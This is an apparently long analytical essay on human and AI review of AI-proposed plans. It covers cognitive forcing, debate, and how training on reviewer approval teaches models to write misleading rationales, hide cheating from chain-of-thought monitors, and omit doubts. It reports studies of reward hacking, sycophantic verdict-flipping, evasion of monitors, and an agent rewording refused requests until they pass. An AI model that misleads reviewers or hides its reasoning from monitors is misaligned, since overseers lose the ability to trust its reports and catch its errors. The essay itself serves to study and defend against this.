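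In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, called cognitive forcing designs. They had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it.

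The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The first row is an estimate calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes but made them slightly less likely to follow good suggestions, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants accepted 48% of the wrong suggestions, down from 64%. If agreeing with the AI counts as approval, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c from about −0.5 to −0.2, so people became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones and also stricter.

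These estimates are rough and cover all three designs together. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the designs, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from answering first. Even with a forcing design, participants given a wrong suggestion did far worse than people who had no AI.

The benefit may depend on whether the reviewer enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped all participants spot the right ingredient, but only those who enjoy such thinking became significantly better at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. An engineer who approves permission requests out of habit might commit to a careless first verdict and learn little from the second look.

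### Radiologists who commit first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists do a task from their daily work, checking each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI system's estimates alongside the image. The other eight gave a provisional reading first, then saw the estimates and could revise it.

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first reading |
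|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Findings missed | 16% | 17% |
| False alarms | 8% | 9% |
| Average time for each image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

Reading first made the radiologists more independent of the AI, but no more accurate. Their d′ was about 2.3, compared with 2.4 for those who saw the AI from the start, and c was nearly the same. The study was small, and Fogliato and colleagues estimated beforehand that it had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI.

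The AI's flags influenced radiologists separately from its confidence estimates. The system marked a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who did their own reading before seeing the AI's output reported 25% and 40%. A small difference in the AI's confidence shouldn't matter that much, so a plan reviewer might do better without a label such as "safe" beside the proposer's estimate.

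The radiologists who read first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments. They revised only about 5% of those where the AI disagreed with them, although the AI was 94% accurate and they were less accurate. A reviewer of the database plan who behaved like this would approve the deletion, then read the proposer's doubt about monthly programs and not change the decision. However, the AI gave the radiologists only an estimate and a flag, so they had no new fact to check. In the simulated peer review by Liu and colleagues, reviewers who received a corrected chart did raise their scores.

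Whether judging first improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who judged first were 4 points more accurate when the AI was wrong and 2 points less accurate when it was right, so judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. In the meal experiment, people who judged first gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right, so the threshold was about a fifth.

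Most proposers will be wrong less often than that, but accuracy isn't the only consideration. If 5% of plans are bad, forcing is the better choice on the meal figures when missing a bad plan is more than about 5 times as harmful as turning down a good one. On the radiologists' figures, the threshold is about 10 times. For deleting the customer database, the ratio was 100. The radiologists' figures are less reliable because a 4-point difference in them is about as large as its standard error.

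The evidence on time is encouraging but limited. Fogliato and colleagues expected a provisional reading to slow people down but found no difference in time, though reading times varied widely. The radiologists who gave a provisional reading first also rated the AI as less useful. In the meal experiment, people tended to trust and like a design less when it made them rely less on wrong suggestions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about plans that AI writing assistants propose, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust. Users who find a review step annoying may turn it off, as many Claude Code users did with permission checks.

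### Models that have already given a verdict

A language model can also commit to a verdict before it reads an argument. Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges in each case had disagreed, so competent experts could defend either outcome.

Each model first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone. Suttle and Lillis then gave it a short argument for the opposite outcome, written by GPT-5.1. In one version, the model read the case and the argument in a fresh prompt, with no sign of its earlier verdict. In the other, the argument arrived as a reply to that verdict in the same conversation. The table shows how often the model then decided against its original verdict:

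| Judge | Fresh prompt | Reply to its own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 93% | 69% |

GPT-5.1 and the large open models stuck to a verdict when they could see they had given it, as a person might. The Claude models did the opposite and gave way much more often. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, because the argument looked like a user's objection.

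The facts and the argument were the same in both versions, so the merits of the case don't explain the 44-point difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In cases this hard, though, a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

The result matters for the last stage of staged disclosure, because a Claude model that reads the proposer's reasons as a reply to its rejection of the deletion may give up the rejection to be agreeable. A fresh copy that reads the plan, context and reasons together would avoid that problem, but the Qwen and DeepSeek models changed their verdicts even more often in a fresh prompt. A company would have to test both arrangements on the model it uses.

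### The case for an opponent

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate before a human judge, hoping it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. For plan review, a second AI system would argue against the plan, ideally with access to everything the proposer knew. The proposer of the database migration has little reason to emphasize that its logs cover only a short period, but an opponent would look for such weaknesses.

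An opponent could change either d′ or c. The invented reviewer has a d′ of 2, with an average impression of +1 for good plans and −1 for bad plans, and an approval threshold of 0. If the rationale raises both averages by 0.5, the reviewer becomes more lenient, with a c of −0.5. If the opponent's case then lowers both averages by 0.5, the reviewer is back where they started, after twice the effort. If it instead lowers the average for good plans by 0.3 and for bad plans by 0.8, because it finds more to criticize in bad plans, the averages become 1.2 and −1.3. Then d′ is 2.5, and the reviewer approves about 10% of bad plans, compared with 16% when shown neither argument.

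Experiments on debate usually compare it with a single adviser assigned to defend either the right or the wrong answer, often at random. Suppose a judge would be right 70% of the time alone and defers to the adviser on 46% of questions, the share estimated earlier for GPT-4.1. The adviser is right half the time, so the judge's accuracy falls to 0.46 × 50% + 0.54 × 70%, or about 61%. In general, an adviser like this lowers the accuracy of any judge who is better than chance, unless it also provides useful facts.

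Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested advisers that had facts the judges lacked. Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two stronger models that had read it argued for different answers. The models could quote the story, and a program checked the quotations. Model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. Judges also did better with a debate than with a single adviser.

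*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. On every task, judges did better with debate than with an adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but on the other tasks this comparison gave mixed results.

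The benefit of debate over no help is clearest when the debaters bring new facts, which is also when a rationale is most useful. If the judge already has the connection logs and can search them well, a debate may add little.

Unlike an adviser assigned an answer at random, a proposer normally recommends a plan it has chosen, and most of those plans may be good. Kenton and colleagues also let advisers choose which answer to defend, and wrong answers still convinced judges less often in debate than with a single adviser. But even a proposer that argues for the plan it rates best can do harm, as DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning did to the judges Tu and colleagues tested on factual questions.

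Both debate experiments used models that are now old. Stronger debaters could produce better evidence or more convincing mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy only modestly.

### Hearing both sides and still deciding

Suttle and Lillis cite a legal principle that courts have long followed, *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"). It protects the parties, but in classical times it also expressed the belief that a judge who hears everyone is more likely to be right. They argue that a judge should be open to good arguments without just siding with the best or most recent advocate. This is also a reasonable standard for a plan reviewer, who should judge the plan on its merits regardless of who argued better.

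In the main experiment, 20 model configurations each judged the 15 cases after reading one argument from each side. Four models of differing ability wrote the arguments, and each argued both sides of every case. If the advocate's skill made no difference, each of the four would win about half the time.

The advocates' skill affected every judge's decisions. On average, the more successful advocate in a pair won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairs, the range was 63% to over 90%. The Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro judges were among the harder to sway, but with these judges the most successful advocates still beat the least successful ones 66% to 79% of the time.

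Showing both sides doesn't cancel the effect of persuasion if one advocate argues better. A company that pairs a flagship proposer with a cheaper, less capable opponent may get approvals that reflect the difference in the models' abilities. The opponent should be at least as capable as the proposer, which roughly doubles the cost of generating the arguments.

Legal substance was part of what persuaded the judges. When a model argued against itself and only one side had a summary of the arguments from the real case, that side won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. But legal expertise may not be enough to predict what else sways a model. Two law graduates, asked which of two arguments would be more persuasive, agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Neither ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, although the model judges consistently found them the least persuasive.

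A judge can also look independent because it can't follow the arguments. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning seemed to be one of the hardest judges to persuade, but its apparent resistance was mostly randomness. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict in 58% of cases, and a one-sided argument persuaded it about 80% of the time. The larger models did better, but swapping the order still reversed 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 14–18% of those from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these reversals are ordinary inconsistency, since the same models departed from their usual verdict in 3–11% of repeated runs with no arguments.

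Because the cases have no agreed answers, d′ can't be calculated, and the experiment can't show whether hearing both sides made the judges more accurate. The experiment does give the company a simple way to test a plan reviewer. It can run the review twice, once with the proposer first and once with the opponent first, and send the plan to a person if the verdicts differ.

### What the safeguards cost

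| Safeguard | Extra work for each plan | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning a model | One sentence | None detected | Slightly stricter at best |
| Having people judge first | No extra time measured for radiologists | Higher in the meal experiment, about the same for radiologists | Stricter in the meal experiment, about the same for radiologists |
| Having a model judge first | One more verdict | Not measured | Not measured, since verdicts moved in different directions in different models |
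| Adding an opponent | One more argument, plus a second verdict to check the order | Accuracy rose when debaters had facts the judge lacked, and results were mixed otherwise | Not reported |

A sentence asking reviewers to be cautious is worth trying because it takes almost no effort to add, but adjusting the approval threshold has the same effect more predictably. Having reviewers judge a plan before they see the rationale is easy enough to use widely, although a company should check that they don't then ignore good advice.

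Assigning an opponent takes more resources than the other safeguards and is easiest to justify for steps that nobody can undo. In the database plan, the company could skip the debate over copying and switching, and assign an equally capable model to argue for keeping the old copy. That model would argue for keeping it even if deletion were safe, so its objection alone isn't evidence that deletion is unsafe. But if it cites a line in the connection log that shows the billing program connecting to the old server, the reviewer can open the log and check.

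## What training does to a rationale that the grader reads

A company can train its proposer on reviewers' verdicts, which changes what the proposer writes. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another language model. If the score is the reviewer's approval, training reinforces whatever in the rationale raises approval, true or not.

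### Two rationales in competition

Suppose the proposer always submits the same plan to migrate a database and delete the old copy. The billing program always needs that copy, so approving the deletion is always a mistake. The proposer has read one week of connection logs and writes either an accurate rationale, saying that a monthly program might still use the old server, or a convincing one, saying that no program does. The reviewer approves the plan 30% of the time after reading the accurate rationale and 60% of the time after reading the convincing one.

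In a very simple form of training, the company collects the approved submissions and trains the proposer to imitate them. The convincing rationale is twice as likely to survive each round, so its odds double. If it starts at 20%, or 1 to 4:

| Rounds of training | Share of convincing rationales | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 36% |
| 1 | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 89% | 57% |
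| 10 | 99.6% | 60% |

The miss rate rises from 36% to 60% even though the plan and the reviewer stay the same. Nobody asked the proposer to mislead, and it doesn't need to know that its claim is false. Real training involves a huge number of possible wordings and changes the model more gradually, but it pushes in the same direction whenever reviewers approve the convincing version more often.

The training also removes the admissions that made informed review attractive. The share of rationales that mention the gap in the logs falls from 80% at the start to almost zero after ten rounds.

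### Evaluators who approved more and judged worse

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect on people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one model to predict human ratings, then trains a second to score well on those predictions. The researchers applied it to two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs.

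For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general ratings of chatbots. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, didn't know whether it came from the model before or after training, and earned more when they were right.

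| | Questions, reward from similar arguments | Questions, reward from chatbot ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators' overall error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Each question in the first column had only two possible answers, and after training the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They were not putting in less effort. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. We can't tell from these figures how much of the change was leniency and how much was a loss of d′, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

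As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. These models' wrong outputs misled people far less often, and accuracy improved. So the problem came from the gap between what was rewarded and what was correct.

The models are old and small, and reviewers might do better with more time, which the researchers didn't test. Still, three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens is reasonably close to the time pressure on an engineer who has a year of logs and a long queue of requests.

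In the programming result, the programs came with no rationale to withhold, but the wrong ones still became harder to catch and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. If a company trains its proposer on a blind reviewer's verdicts, the rationale gets no reward, but training can still make the plans look sounder than they are.

### Grading the reasoning text

A company could try to prevent this by having the grader read the chain of thought and mark down any sign of cheating. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning. The lesson, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), is that such training can teach a model to keep misbehaving but make it harder to see in its reasoning.

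Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to write programs that passed the tests it could see while keeping its reasoning from raising a monitor's suspicion. Hidden tests showed that the resulting model cheated on 86.3% of problems. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the other solutions, so it was no better than chance. The researchers deliberately picked a version of the model that hid its cheating well, so the figures describe a severe case rather than a typical one.

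The toy case shows why this happens. Split the convincing rationales, which make up 20% at the start, into two equal groups. In one, the proposer's reasoning notes the gap in the logs and the rationale leaves it out. In the other, the gap appears nowhere. Now compare a grader that reads only the rationale with one that also reads the reasoning and approves just 30% of plans if it finds the doubt in either place:

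| Where the proposer mentions the gap | Start | After ten rounds, grader reads the rationale | After ten rounds, grader reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and rationale | 80% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning only | 10% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| Nowhere | 10% | 49.8% | 99.1% |

The rationale is an unreliable warning whether or not the grader reads it. A monitor that reads it later finds the doubt in half of the cases if the grader never read it, and almost never if the grader did.

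### Grading only the output

In the middle column, the reasoning mentioned the doubt in 90% of cases at the start but only 50% after ten rounds, although no grader read the reasoning. Reasoning that raises a doubt tends to lead to a rationale that mentions it, and such a rationale is approved less often, so training also reduces how often the reasoning raises doubts. In a real model, the same weights produce both texts, so a habit of leaving out doubts could also spread directly from one to the other.

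The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hadida and others in which training on outputs alone produced reasoning that hid things, even on tasks the model hadn't trained on. They also cite an experiment by Haskins and others in which a model learned from documents describing a monitor to hide its reasoning, without being rewarded for it.

OpenAI's results are more reassuring. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked two of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability, which even rose early in training. But it covered only two runs, and OpenAI doesn't rule out a decline at larger scales. Although average monitorability held up, it fell on some tasks that the models could do with little reasoning, where the chain of thought became shorter during training. The later GPT-6 Astra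 writes shorter reasoning than its predecessor and is harder to monitor.

Another experiment in the same work fits the middle column of the table. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint. Monitors improved more when they could read the model's new reasoning than when they could read only its new answers. The models revealed less in their answers to the user than in their reasoning.

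### Graders that don't see what monitors see

OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model learns that it can think without punishment. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a model's reasoning may therefore contain things that training teaches it not to show in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI researchers Korbak, Carroll and Baker, who study how well models can control their own reasoning text, refer to the company's ongoing commitment not to put direct optimisation pressure on its frontier models' reasoning.

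In September 2026, OpenAI turned this into advice for the industry. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines for that documentation include a rule that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover training, not deployment.

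OpenAI does the opposite once a model is in use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring frontier models across most internal and external deployments, and counts a model's chain of thought as part of what makes the model possible to monitor.

These two positions are consistent because only a grader's verdict changes the model. A monitor can read an admission and block the plan without making the next proposer less likely to write one. The distinction is therefore more between scoring and monitoring than between training and use. OpenAI's guidelines also recommend live monitors during training that can pause a run but don't assign rewards.

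A company can easily grade the reasoning by accident. It does so, though more slowly, if it retrains its proposer until the monitor stops raising alarms, or if it trains on logged transcripts after removing the ones a monitor flagged. A coding agent can also reword a refused request until the reviewer accepts it, which selects for convincing wording within a single session but doesn't change the model.

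Companies have also shown graders the chain of thought by accident. OpenAI found that this had happened during parts of training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward signal while training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an earlier error had affected fewer episodes for Opus 4.6.

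OpenAI saw no clear damage from accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training. The graders' scores were about the same with and without the reasoning, and monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly accepts that analysis. Its author wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of his concern about the incident.

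The remaining concern is that small pressures could add up over very long training. In the toy case, suppose the convincing rationale wins approval only 1% more often, say 30.3% of the time instead of 30%. After ten rounds its odds are up by a tenth, which would be hard to notice. After 1,000 rounds they have grown about 20,000-fold. The reviewer gives the example of a model that mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes. If the grader marked it down only in those episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same. He thinks it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the models learned to suppress concerning thoughts of this kind.

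He also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake, because spillover from grading outputs could plausibly matter more than the small amount of reasoning that graders saw. I think the toy case supports at least the direction of his claim.

Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning doesn't shield the part of the rationale that the proposer addresses to its reviewer from training pressure. Graders normally read that part because it is an output, so a reviewer should expect training to have shaped it to win approval more than it shaped the chain of thought. This is another reason to question designs like Codex's, in which the reviewer reads the agent's messages to the user but not its hidden reasoning.

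### Training explanations that a weaker checker can follow

Selection can also work in the reviewer's favour if false claims are rejected often enough. If the reviewer opens the full connection log in a share q of cases and always rejects the false claim there, the convincing rationale wins approval (1 − q) × 60% of the time. It then beats the accurate one, which wins 30% of the time, only if q is below 50%. With reinforcement learning, the company can also subtract points when the reviewer catches a false claim. If the reviewer checks 10% of cases, the penalty has to be at least 2.4 times the reward for an approval to remove the convincing rationale's advantage, since 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.3.

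That may be the best argument for requiring citations that software can check, since they raise q with little effort. But the penalty also rewards vagueness, because nobody can catch a claim that is too vague to check.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. They first found that a model rewarded only for correct answers to school maths problems became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Grading on results alone, which protected Wen and colleagues' evaluators, can therefore produce work that people struggle to review.

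Their alternative runs in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. The next round's verifier learns from the solutions of earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

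Over the rounds, it took longer to train a prover that could fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately, even though no person had taken part in the training. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's and were correct much more often, but they were correct less often than those of the model trained on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

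Unlike in the toy case, the helpful prover is rewarded for being convincing only when it is right. That requires an answer key, which exists for school maths but not for most database migrations. A company could build one by rehearsing plans on sealed copies of its systems and recording what broke, or by planting flaws. But a rehearsal would probably miss the billing program, and the prover would then be rewarded for arguing convincingly for the deletion.

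The method also worked only within a range of verifier sizes. Training was stable when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's training computation, but unstable at 1/10,000. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model like itself, though they can't rule out poor settings as the cause. If they are right, a copy of the proposer would be a bad choice of verifier for this kind of training. The finding that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed.

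Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the tax by separating the model's chain of thought from its proof that the answer is correct. For a plan, the proposer would reason in private, ungraded text and then write a separate justification, trained to be easy to check. This fits well with hiding the reasoning from graders.

Anwar and colleagues go further and train the reasoning itself to be informative, without letting a monitor score it. The model writes several chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt, and each chain of thought earns

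reward = [ln P(output given its own reasoning) − ln(average P(output) over all the sampled reasoning)] ÷ length of the output

where P is the probability that the model itself assigns. Suppose the proposer writes two pieces of reasoning, and the plan to keep the old copy has a probability of 90% after its own reasoning and 10% after the other. The average is 50%, so the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 before dividing by length. If the plan were equally likely after both, the reasoning would reveal nothing about the choice and earn zero. A second term discourages the model from changing what follows from a given piece of reasoning, so that it doesn't invent a private code.

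Applied to the model that had learned to hide its cheating, the method had these average results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the model cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Monitor's d′ | −0.3 | 1.4 |

Cheating that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of problems to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, because training shifted it towards reasoning that led to honest programs. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

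The experiments used either models that the researchers had deliberately damaged or fairly small ones, and nobody has yet shown that the gains last through further training or hold up when a model tries to evade monitors. Plan review adds another difficulty, because this training makes the reasoning more informative about the output, and a reviewer of the database plan can already see that it deletes the old copy. The reviewer needs to learn that the proposer read only one week of logs, and reasoning that omits this fact can still let a reader predict the deletion perfectly.
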